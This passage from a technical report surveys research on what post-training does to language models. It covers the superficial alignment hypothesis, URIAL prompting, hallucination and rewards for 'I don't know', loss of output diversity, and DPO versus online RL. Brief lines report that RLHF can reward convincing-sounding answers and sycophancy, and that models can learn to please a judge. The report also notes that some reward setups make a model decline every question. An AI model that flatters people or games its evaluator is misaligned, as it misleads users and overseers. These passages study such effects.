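Olmo 3 also improved when its developers changed the training data but kept the same objective. After pretraining on 5.9 trillion tokens, they continued next-token prediction on 100 billion tokens of selected text, and the smaller model's average on a group of tests that includes CoQA, DROP and SQuAD rose from 68.5 to 71.3. The new text included instructions with answers and examples of step-by-step reasoning, which once belonged to post-training. Modern base models have often already learned some of what SFT used to teach, which makes comparisons between base and tuned models harder to interpret.

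Ettinger and colleagues released checkpoints from every stage, including versions trained with RL from the base model without SFT. Their main tests after post-training cover mathematics, reasoning, code, instruction following, knowledge and chat, but include no separate test of reading comprehension. Running minimal-pair tests on these checkpoints would isolate RL's effect on grammar better than comparing finished chat models.

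### Understanding what a speaker means

Post-training makes a much larger difference in pragmatics, the part of functional competence that involves explaining what someone means. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,300 test items built around pairs of replies that convey the same fact in different ways. In one item, a colleague asks on a Friday, "Are you going to the gym?" One reply is a plain yes with a reason, and the other is "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model has to explain what the speaker intends by each reply and why someone might choose it over the other.

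GPT-4.1 graded the explanations from 1 to 10 against reference answers. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6, and models after DPO generally scored 8 or more. Yu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 choose between explanations from successive stages. The two Llama models in the table are the Tülu 3 checkpoints.

| Model | SFT preferred to base | DPO preferred to SFT |
|---|---|---|
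| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 43.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 73.7% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 61.3% | 90.4% |

SFT helped three of these models but made the largest OLMo 2 slightly worse, while DPO helped all four. The base models scored about 6, which suggests that they often caught the speaker's intention, but the test can't separate understanding a remark from explaining it well. Preference training directly rewards clear and complete explanations, and the judge was itself a chat model. Human ratings of a sample agreed fairly well with the judge, but people also tend to prefer well-written explanations.

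DPO lowered the larger Tülu 3 model's reading score on DROP by 3 points, yet nine times out of ten the judge preferred the explanations of conversations it wrote after DPO. Preference training could have taught the model something about sarcasm and tact that DROP doesn't measure, but it could also have taught the model to write the kind of explanation that a judge likes. In a fairer test, both checkpoints would choose the speaker's meaning from a list.

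## 2023 to 2026: how little it takes to make a base model answer questions

If post-training mainly changes how a model answers, a small amount of it should achieve much of the same effect as full post-training. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by giving base models a few examples, or only a prompt, and comparing them with fully post-trained models.

### A thousand examples and no rewards

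Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a useful assistant.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens, using the next-token loss and no RL. Most of the examples came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories. The researchers wrote another 200. They chose varied prompts but kept the responses in the style of a helpful assistant.

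Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 new prompts. They rated its answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, Claude's 46% and Bard's 58%. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, the figure was 65%. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, which suggests that which examples were used mattered more than how many.

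The LIMA experiment shows that a model can become a good assistant without RL, but not how much RL would have added. GPT-4, Claude, Bard and DaVinci003 all started from different pretrained models, and Zhou and colleagues did not train an RLHF version of LLaMA for comparison. Human preferences also shaped LIMA's training data, because the researchers took only the top answer to each Stack Exchange question, and only if users had given it a score of at least 10.

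LIMA could hold a coherent conversation even though none of its 1,000 training examples contained one. Adding 30 dialogues made it much better at this. Thirty dialogues are too few to teach conversation from scratch, so they probably helped the model use what it had learned from dialogue in its pretraining text.

### Replaying a chat model's answer

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined the effects of post-training token by token. Their method has three steps.

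1. A chat model answers a question, always choosing its most likely next token.
2. At each position in the answer, the base model receives the question and everything the chat model has written so far.
3. The researchers record where the chat model's next token ranks among the base model's predictions.

Over 1,000 prompts, the chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time on average, and among its top three 92.2% of the time. In an answer about Chihuahuas, the two models agreed on the breed's name and most of the facts about its size. The tokens outside the top three, which Lin and colleagues call shifted, were mostly related to style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". They were most common near the start of an answer.

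Lin and colleagues compared three chat models with their base versions. One had gone through RLHF and the other two only SFT. All three had similarly few shifted tokens, many of them the same, so this pattern is not specific to RL.

The method makes a base model look more capable than it is when writing alone, because the base model always continues from the chat model's text. It could write a fluent answer after "Thank you for asking! The", but it might rarely have started that way itself. Many tokens, such as "you" after "Thank", are also easy to predict in any fluent text.

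Shifting even a small share of tokens can greatly change what a model produces. At the average rate, a 200-token answer contains about 16 shifted tokens. If the base model gave each one a probability of 5%, it would write that exact answer less than once in $10^{20}$ attempts. It might write other good answers much more often, so this figure doesn't measure its ability.

### Three examples in a prompt

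Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour from base models without further training. They wrote a 1,011-token prompt, called URIAL, with general instructions and three sample answers. The answers are friendly, give details, often in a list, and end with a short summary. In one, the assistant declines to help torture a friend who stole money and offers constructive advice instead.

GPT-4 rated the models' answers from 1 to 5. "Simple prompt" here means a template that marks where the question ends and the answer should begin.

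| Model | Method | Helpfulness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Base, simple prompt | 3.05 | 3.83 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Base, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.81 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | SFT and RLHF | 4.10 | 4.83 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Base, URIAL | 4.57 | 4.89 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | SFT | 4.36 | 4.87 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | Base, simple prompt | 3.70 | 4.31 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | Base, URIAL | 4.72 | 4.95 |
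| Llama 2, 70 billion | SFT and RLHF | 4.50 | 4.92 |

Of these measures, clarity is the closest to basic language ability, and the prompt alone raised the base models' clarity to the level of the post-trained models. The base models could therefore already write clearly, even though they scored lower for clarity with a simple prompt. The style of the examples also mattered. With ordinary, plainly written examples, the smaller Llama 2 scored only 4.33 for clarity and 3.32 for helpfulness.

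Later tests were less favourable to prompting. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found that most post-trained models scored higher on MT-Bench than their base versions did when prompted with URIAL. In MT-Bench, a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and each answer is rated from 1 to 10. The base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 on first questions and 5.04 on follow-ups, while the post-trained version scored 8.96 and 9.03.

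Part of the gap on follow-up questions came from the prompt, because each of URIAL's examples contains only one question. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two questions each, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B improved from 5.31 to 6.44 on follow-ups. The post-trained version scored 7.73.

Zhao and colleagues also found that much of URIAL's success depended on Lin and colleagues' generation settings, which penalized repetition and then always picked the most likely token. With these settings, a base Mistral model scored 6.61 on first questions without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Increasing the randomness hurt the base model much more than its post-trained version. So one practical effect of post-training is to make poor continuations less likely, which lets a model write well under a wider range of settings.

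The most direct comparison used the same question-and-answer pairs either as examples in the prompt or as SFT data to update the model's parameters. With a small number of high-quality pairs, the two methods scored almost the same on first questions, but SFT did clearly better on follow-up questions.

### Where a small change is not enough

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested whether a few examples are also enough for tasks with objectively correct answers. They fine-tuned several base models on increasing amounts of data for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require combining facts. Performance $P$ kept rising with the number of examples $D$, roughly as a power law:

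$$P \propto D^{1/b}.$$

The constant $b$ depends on the model and task. If $b$ were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.8.

They also fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of new GSM8K problems, and the GSM8K-trained model solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to those problems, it chose the LIMA-trained model's 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K-trained model's 0.24% of the time. Preference comparisons like those used to evaluate LIMA can therefore miss large differences in ability.

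The errors suggest that the hypothesis is right about format but not about reasoning. The models learned the required format from about 100 examples, while their reasoning kept improving with more data. But all of this improvement came from SFT, not RL, and the tests measured functional skills, so they don't show whether more post-training would improve grammar or simple comprehension.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, measured how much of post-training's effect they could reproduce by training only the output layer of base Llama 2 models. This layer turns the network's internal activity into a score for each possible next token. They trained it to match the chat model's probabilities. The new layer could make the model favour certain words, but it could not change how the network processed the context.

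| Test and model size | Base | New output layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 7 billion | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| School mathematics, 13 billion | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, 7 billion | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| TruthfulQA, 13 billion | 23% | 55% | 71% |

Across both sizes, the new output layer recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. It also eliminated toxic and unsafe responses in the tests, as full post-training did. The remaining gap in mathematics shows that post-training did more than adjust the choice of words at the last step.

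One of their examples shows how a single token can make an answer wrong. Someone buys three dozen donuts at \$68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at \$80 and six dozen cheesecakes at \$55. The base model added the three prices and answered \$203. With the new output layer, it correctly calculated the costs of the three items as \$204, \$160 and \$330, but gave the total as \$894. The chat model gave the correct total, \$694.

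When Chen and colleagues replayed the chat model's answer through the base model, the base model's first choice for the leading digit was 8 instead of 6. The sentence is equally good English with either digit, but only one is correct. If 6 was the base model's second choice, Lin and colleagues' method would count it among the 92.2% of tokens in the top three. High agreement therefore doesn't prove that the remaining differences are superficial.

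### How much information a base model needs

Part of this dispute is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the word with a quantity. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a chosen score on it. When the program can use a model with parameters $\theta$, the complexity is

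$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}.$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score, and $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ with access to the model. The hypothesis is that for many difficult tasks, a short program can reach the target score if it can use a pretrained model.

The program might contain a prompt, training examples with fine-tuning code, or a small set of extra parameters, all measured in bits so they can be compared. The researchers compress the text using the model's own predictions, so each token takes about as many bits as its surprisal. No general method can find the shortest possible program, so their results are upper limits on the information needed.

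The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reached 72.2% on GSM8K with a program of only about 545 bytes, and 78.4% with one of 151 kilobytes. None of the base models tested scored above 29.6% without a program.

The translation result is more directly about language. A program of about 500 bytes raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's English-to-French score from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU. Most of those bytes were the script for running the model. Like the single example that improved GPT-3's translation, the program must have drawn on French the model had already learned.

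Reaching a base model's best score could take much more information. The smaller Olmo 3 needed about 625 kilobytes on GSM8K and 3 megabytes on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows checkable instructions such as "use only lowercase". SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, kept improving on GSM8K until about 6.2 gigabytes. Programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference for the post-trained versions of both models.

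The 6.2-gigabyte figure probably greatly overstates what SmolLM3 needed to learn. It is about the size of the whole model, which suggests that the program stored a fine-tuned copy. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the training data for this task at about 4 megabytes. In principle, a program that contained the data and repeated the training could reach the same score.

These results partly support both sides. Most of the performance came from pretraining, as Zhou and colleagues argued. No program the researchers tried got the smaller Olmo 3 above 1.1% on GSM8K without pretraining, compared with a best score of 67.6% with it. But Raghavendra and colleagues were right that a few examples don't bring out a model's best performance. The larger Olmo 3's last 6 points on GSM8K took about 280 times as much information as reaching 72.2%. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to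 82.8%, so it did more than make existing performance easier to reach.

The comparison doesn't isolate RL, because Olmo 3's post-training included both SFT and RLVR. Both models had also seen training data for GSM8K and IFEval during post-training, which may partly explain why they needed so little further help. On IFEval, even the base models benefited indirectly from RL, because their fine-tuning examples were responses from another Olmo 3 model trained with RLVR, and the researchers kept only those that followed the instructions.

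### Chatbot text in pretraining data

A few examples may be enough to make a recent base model answer questions because its pretraining text already contains many chatbot answers. That text can include conversations that users posted online, articles written by chatbots, and instruction data that developers added deliberately. If so, some of the apparent effect of pretraining on human writing comes from the post-training of earlier models.

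Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, provide the best evidence of how common AI text has become. They analysed more than 5 million pages from Common Crawl, a web archive that supplies much of the text used in pretraining, and corrected for AI detectors' errors. The share of pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026. The share was 11.6% on the most central websites and 27.5% on the least central.

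This is only a rough guide to models' training data, because Visokay and colleagues counted pages rather than tokens, most AI text is not in the form of a conversation, and developers filter the web before training on it. But even a tiny share could matter. If one token in a million came from chatbot conversations, a training set of 15 trillion tokens would contain 15 million of them, 20 times as many as in LIMA's examples. The two amounts aren't directly comparable, since text scattered through pretraining may have less effect than examples used at the end of training.

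AI text on the web is unlikely to explain LIMA's results, because LIMA's base model dates from early 2023, when such text was still rare. AI text is a bigger problem for newer models, especially when developers don't disclose their training data. Lambert describes contamination of the Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 base models as a substantial confounding factor in much early work on RLVR. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reduced the problem in most of their experiments by using checkpoints from the end of the first pretraining stage, before developers added more specialized data.

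Models trained only on old text give cleaner evidence that models don't need chatbot text to learn to understand language. For *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Some later material slipped in, but the training data still contained almost no chatbot text. On core language understanding, the model performed similarly to one with the same design and training compute that was trained on the modern web.

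Making talkie a good assistant took more work. Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned it on material from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used online DPO, in which the model writes new responses during training and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares them. Unlike ordinary DPO, this is a form of RL as this report uses the term. The judge's average rating of talkie's instruction-following rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.

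This is a sizeable gain from preference training in a model trained on little chatbot text. But reference books are poor examples of how to hold a conversation, and the same judge guided the training and graded the result. A fairer comparison would have started with SFT on examples as carefully chosen as LIMA's.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, came closer to repeating LIMA with historical text. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on English published from 1700 to 1913, then fine-tuned one version on 1,000 examples whose responses used almost only words from old documents, and another version on about 288,000 examples. They report that their tuned models performed comparably to other historical models whose tuning relied on modern language models. Claude Opus wrote the instructions for the 1,000 examples, so modern AI still had some influence.

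The helpful style may come largely from human writing. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in the internal activity of post-trained Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models that corresponds to their assistant persona. When the researchers strengthened the same direction in the base models, those models tended to describe themselves as helpful kinds of people. The researchers conclude that the persona builds mainly on human characters the base models had already learned, and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI.

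## 2023 to 2026: what preference training does to writing and truthfulness

If a thousand good examples can turn a base model into an assistant, developers need another reason to train with rewards. In 2023, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a talk that imitation teaches a model to make things up. Goldberg (2023) set out the argument at greater length in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* and concluded that truthful models require RL.

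### The argument from invented answers

The news site The Decoder reported one of Schulman's examples, in which an SFT dataset pairs the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" with the answer "Solo". If the model learned about the film in pretraining, this example teaches it to state facts it has learned. If it did not, the loss still pushes it to produce a title. The model may memorize only this answer, which does no harm. But if it learns anything more general, it learns to give a title whether or not it has learned the right one. Developers can't easily remove such examples, because they don't know which facts the model has learned.

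With RL, the model gives its own answer and the reward depends on whether that answer is right. The table shows the average reward under two scoring rules for a fact the model would get right 90% of the time and for one it would get right 10% of the time.

| Scoring rule | Response | 90% likely to be right | 10% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 1, anything else −1 | Answer | 0.8 | −0.8 |
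| | "I don't know" | −1 | −1 |
| Right 1, "I don't know" 0, wrong −1 | Answer | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| | "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

Under the first rule, a guess always earns at least as much as "I don't know", so RL encourages invention just as SFT does. Under the second, answering pays only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. More generally, if "I don't know" earns $a$ and a wrong answer earns $-c$, answering pays when the chance $p$ of being right satisfies

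$$p > \frac{a+c}{1+c}.$$

The argument therefore supports RL only with a particular kind of reward. Goldberg recommended a high reward for right answers, a fairly low one for "I don't know" and a large penalty for wrong answers. Goldberg noted that a model that never outputs "I don't know" can't be rewarded for it, so it may need some SFT first.

Goldberg's argument covers only questions a model must answer from memory. One reader objected that in the InstructGPT results, the SFT models invented information less often than the RLHF models, but those results came from tasks such as summarizing, where the prompt contains the relevant text.

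### Teaching a model facts it doesn't know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the effect of unfamiliar facts in SFT. They asked a base version of Google's PaLM 2 about each fact many times and classed the fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

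The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and as it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell steadily. After 50 passes through a dataset of only unknown facts, it correctly answered 55.8% of questions about facts it had previously got right every time. After the same amount of training on reliably known facts, it correctly answered 98.4% of those questions.

Most of this damage came late in training. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, removing the unknown facts from the mixtures made almost no difference. Short SFT runs may therefore do little of this damage.

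Schulman would say that the model had learned a habit of answering without knowledge. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found evidence for a different cause. They taught models which countries made-up places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The models knew nothing about either kind, so a habit of guessing should have developed equally in both cases.

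After training on a million facts about places with realistic names, the model's accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points. When codes replaced the names, it never fell by more than 4 points. In a smaller experiment, the researchers made the names less realistic in steps, and the drop shrank from 10.3 points to 7.2, 3.8 and 2.1. They conclude that new facts interfere with similar old ones. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece makes the model more likely to place Milan in Greece.

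Kaplan and colleagues prevented most of this loss without a reward. They added a penalty for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of the model, much like the KL penalty in RLHF. In their main experiment, the loss of known facts fell from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new ones. If RLHF preserves knowledge better than plain SFT, the KL penalty could be responsible rather than the reward.

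These experiments explain why models lose the ability to recall facts. They don't test Schulman's main claim, which is about questions the model could never answer.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested that claim more directly. They trained two chat models on factual questions, using both scoring rules above, and compared RL with several kinds of SFT. For one kind of SFT, they sampled 256 answers to each question and changed the target to "I don't know" if none was right. For another, they trained the model on its own responses, keeping one that reached the right answer for each question, or one that ended in "I don't know" if the model never got it right.

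The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of questions, without access to documents. The last column is the remainder.

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" as some targets | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| SFT on the model's own filtered responses | 31.7% | 56.8% | 11.5% |
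| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| RL, right or wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| RL, with a separate score for "I don't know" | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

After SFT on correct answers, the model stopped admitting ignorance, as Schulman predicted. RL with a right-or-wrong reward had the same effect. Giving "I don't know" its own score cut wrong answers by more than half and barely reduced right ones.

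SFT can also teach a model to say "I don't know", but here the resulting model was much less selective about when to say it. The SFT version trained on "I don't know" targets declined about as many questions as the best RL model but got about a third fewer right. On school mathematics, which was not in the training data, it declined 91.3% of problems, while the RL model declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

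Training on filtered responses is the tightest control for what RL adds, and it barely changed the results for Llama. This is good evidence that RL can add something imitation lacks. One likely reason is that filtering never directly makes a wrong answer less probable. Another is that the researchers chose the SFT targets before training began, while RL keeps testing the model as it changes.

RL made the model better at judging when to answer, but it did not add knowledge, as the share of right answers did not rise. The result also depended on a reward for truth, since RLHF left the model wrong slightly more often than before. Schulman had acknowledged this problem, saying that RLHF rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right". *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) likewise lists sycophancy among the ways RLHF can make a model less truthful.

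The reward for "I don't know" determines how cautious the model becomes. If a right answer earns +1 and a wrong answer −1, rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for "I don't know" make answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively. Wei and colleagues tried these three values on questions with supporting documents, and the model declined to answer 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of them. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar trade-off between raising accuracy and reducing wrong answers.

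Training can also make a model decline to answer too often. Under GRPO, if a group of responses contains only wrong answers and "I don't know", then "I don't know" always scores highest. *KARL* (2026) reports that such groups can lead a model to decline everything before it has found the right answers. Every response then earns the same reward, so the model stops learning.

Imitation can pass on truthful behaviour if the two models contain the same knowledge. Chen and colleagues trained an output layer to copy the smaller Llama 2 chat model, and it recovered nearly all of the chat model's gain on TruthfulQA. Fine-tuning the base model on LIMA's examples raised its score only from 34% to 42%. Goldberg had warned against copying a model with different knowledge, but here the base and chat models came from the same pretraining.

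### Why rewards reduce variety

Next-token prediction rewards a model for matching how often people write each continuation. Suppose 40% of stories in the training data open with the weather, 30% with dialogue, 20% with a character and 10% with a letter. The loss is lowest when the model gives the four openings those probabilities. If it put all its probability on dialogue, its loss would be very high on the other 70% of stories.

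A reward has no such requirement. If the average reward is 0.8 for dialogue, 0.6 for weather and 0.5 for the other two, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the formula for the KL-penalised optimum gives the following changes in probability.

| Opening | Human writing | Reward | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 40% | 0.6 | 15% |
| Dialogue | 30% | 0.8 | 81% |
| Character | 20% | 0.5 | 3% |
| Letter | 10% | 0.5 | 1% |

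Readers here like dialogue only a little more than other openings, but the model now uses it four times in five. Variety, measured as the exponential of the entropy, falls from 3.6 to 1.8. This measure gives the number of equally common openings that would be just as varied. In practice, RL can concentrate probability even when every output earns the same reward, as the constant-reward experiments in translation showed.

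Kirk and colleagues (2023) compared RLHF with SFT and found that RLHF models generalized better to inputs unlike their training data but wrote less varied text. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the loss appeared both among answers to the same prompt and across different prompts. It also cites *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which found very similar outputs across many families and sizes of post-trained models. Developers can recover some variety by replacing the KL penalty with penalties based on other measures of divergence, but *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this makes the model follow preferences less closely.

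### Which stage of training loses the variety

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The post-trained versions strongly favoured 7, and Meta's own chat version chose it most of the time. The base model also chose 7 more than any other number, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training had exaggerated an existing preference.

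They also had the models play hide-and-seek against a program that had their probabilities for seven hiding places and always searched the most likely one. A model that chose at random would win about 86% of rounds. The post-trained versions below are successive stages of Tülu 3.

| Llama 3.1 version | Rounds won, 8 billion | Rounds won, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 66.9% | 75.5% |
| After SFT | 40.9% | 53.1% |
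| After DPO | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| After RLVR | 22.4% | 33.2% |

Most of the loss came during SFT and DPO. The final RL stage made little difference, although its rewards were for mathematics and checkable instructions rather than human preferences.

Karouzos and colleagues found that SFT could cause even more of the loss in diversity. They compared three sets of 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. The "Think" models went through SFT on reasoning examples from two other models. The "Instruct" models started from the Think SFT checkpoint and were then trained on data from a wider range of sources. The third set was trained only with RL, starting from the base model. For each prompt on 15 tasks, they sampled 16 answers and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

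| Models | Change after SFT | Change after DPO | Change after RL | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL only | | | | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's variety. The large losses from SFT fit the account of next-token prediction above, because a model matches whatever text it learns from, and here that text was two models' answers, which are much less varied than web text. One of the two models, DeepSeek R1, had already been through RL, so SFT may have passed on some loss of variety that RL had caused.

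The RL-only result shows that training with rewards need not reduce variety much. It is weaker evidence about RLHF, because these models were not rewarded for writing that people prefer.

### Preference data without RL

Because much of the change in writing comes from preference data, developers might not need RL to use it. DPO, the method behind Tülu 3's largest gains in chat, trains on the comparisons directly. It starts from the KL-penalised optimum, which can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of probabilities:

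$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z.$$

The constant $Z$ is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

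Suppose $\beta$ is 1, and training makes the preferred response $y_w$ 1.5 times as likely as it was and the rejected response $y_l$ half as likely. The ratio of $y_w$'s probability to $y_l$'s triples, so the predicted probability that people prefer $y_w$ rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

The loss depends only on that ratio, so it would be the same if the preferred response became half as likely and the rejected one a sixth as likely. DPO can therefore move probability to responses that nobody compared. RL samples from the current model, so it can find such responses and score them.

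In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues (2025) asked why RL should do better than DPO, since the reward model learns from the same comparisons and sampling from the language model adds no new human judgments. They proved that RLHF and DPO have the same solution under ideal conditions, including perfect optimization and equally expressive reward and language models.

In their experiments, ordinary and online DPO performed differently, even though both used the same loss and the same human comparisons. They trained small Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare the results with human summaries. Online DPO was the RL condition. The model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair.

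| Training | Preferred to human summary, 1.4 billion | Preferred to human summary, 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| SFT, then twice as much DPO | 52.2% | |
| SFT, then online DPO | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| SFT, then DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Ordinary DPO achieved about four fifths of online DPO's gain at both sizes. Learning from the model's own summaries added about 6 points in the same number of training steps. Much of what people credit to RLHF may therefore come from preference data, but RL appears to make better use of it.

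Swamy and colleagues argue that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule for good summaries from limited data, and RL then searches only for ways of writing that satisfy such a rule. DPO has the harder task of learning to write well directly from the comparisons.

If this explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers tested two such cases. With summaries of only two words, online DPO raised the win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%. When the score was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary the model isn't given, online DPO did no better than ordinary DPO (0.352 against 0.354).

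Both results fit the explanation, but each test changed more than the difficulty of judging. Two-word summaries, for example, also leave much less room for better writing. The researchers tested five other explanations and found evidence against each, so theirs is the best supported so far. The evidence for it still comes mainly from one task and small models.

### Choosing the best of several answers

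Best-of-n sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of $n$ responses, is a useful baseline for RL because it uses only what the model can already write. Stiennon and colleagues had found best-of-n and RL about equally good at the same average reward. If 5% of a model's responses are excellent and the reward model always scores them highest, choosing from 25 samples produces an excellent response 72% of the time.

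Best-of-n changes the distribution of responses surprisingly little. Its KL divergence from the original model is at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is about 2.3 for 25 samples. To move as far as Stiennon and colleagues' final RLHF models (14 to 18), best-of-n would need at least three million samples per prompt. A large shift in probabilities during RL is therefore weak evidence of a large improvement in writing, since much smaller shifts can also produce clear gains.

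Swamy and colleagues tested whether judging summaries is easier than writing them. They used best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes several summaries and a reward model picks the best. A larger reward model did not choose noticeably better summaries, but a larger language model wrote better ones. The quality of the available summaries therefore limited the results.

Taking the most common of several sampled answers can also make a model more truthful without further training. When Wei and colleagues did this with the original Llama chat model, using more samples produced more right answers, more "I don't know" answers and fewer wrong ones. SFT on correct answers and RL with a right-or-wrong reward both removed most of this benefit, because the trained models almost never answered "I don't know".

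The main practical drawback of best-of-n is the computation needed to write $n$ responses for every answer. RL does the selection during training, so the finished model needs to write only one.

### Gains and losses in the writing itself

Preference training can improve the quality of stories while making them less varied. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests, an AI judge preferred stories from the fully post-trained Olmo 3 models to the base model's more than 97% of the time. But 16 stories from the base model were about as varied as 6.9 completely different stories, compared with about 2.6 for 16 stories from a post-trained model. The Think model's stories were more alike in meaning than the base model's, even though they used more varied words and phrases.

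The models trained only with RL kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but the judge preferred their stories only about half the time, so their stories had not improved. The models' rewards had nothing to do with stories, and RL does not improve writing in general as a side effect of training on other tasks.

None of these experiments measured fluency separately from overall preference, so they give no reason to revise the earlier finding that base models already write fluent English. The gains are clearer for relevance and style, which people and AI judges notice when they compare whole responses. DPO and best-of-n are strong alternatives to RL for improving these qualities. The case for RL is stronger for factual accuracy, where RL with the right reward made a model much less likely to invent answers than SFT did.

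Training that improves style can also reduce originality. In a small contest judged by people, West and Potts found that base models wrote the most original poems, while post-trained models tended to write more pleasant ones.

Some of the lost variety isn't worth keeping, because wrong answers also make a set of responses more varied. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers. On an instruction-following test, 83% remained, so the model had become much more uniform even when it was right. The figure was only 38% on a set of short programming problems, where most of the missing variety had been errors. They also cite 2025 work finding that preference-trained models can be more varied than others when only high-quality outputs are counted.

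## 2024 to 2026: rewards for answers that can be checked

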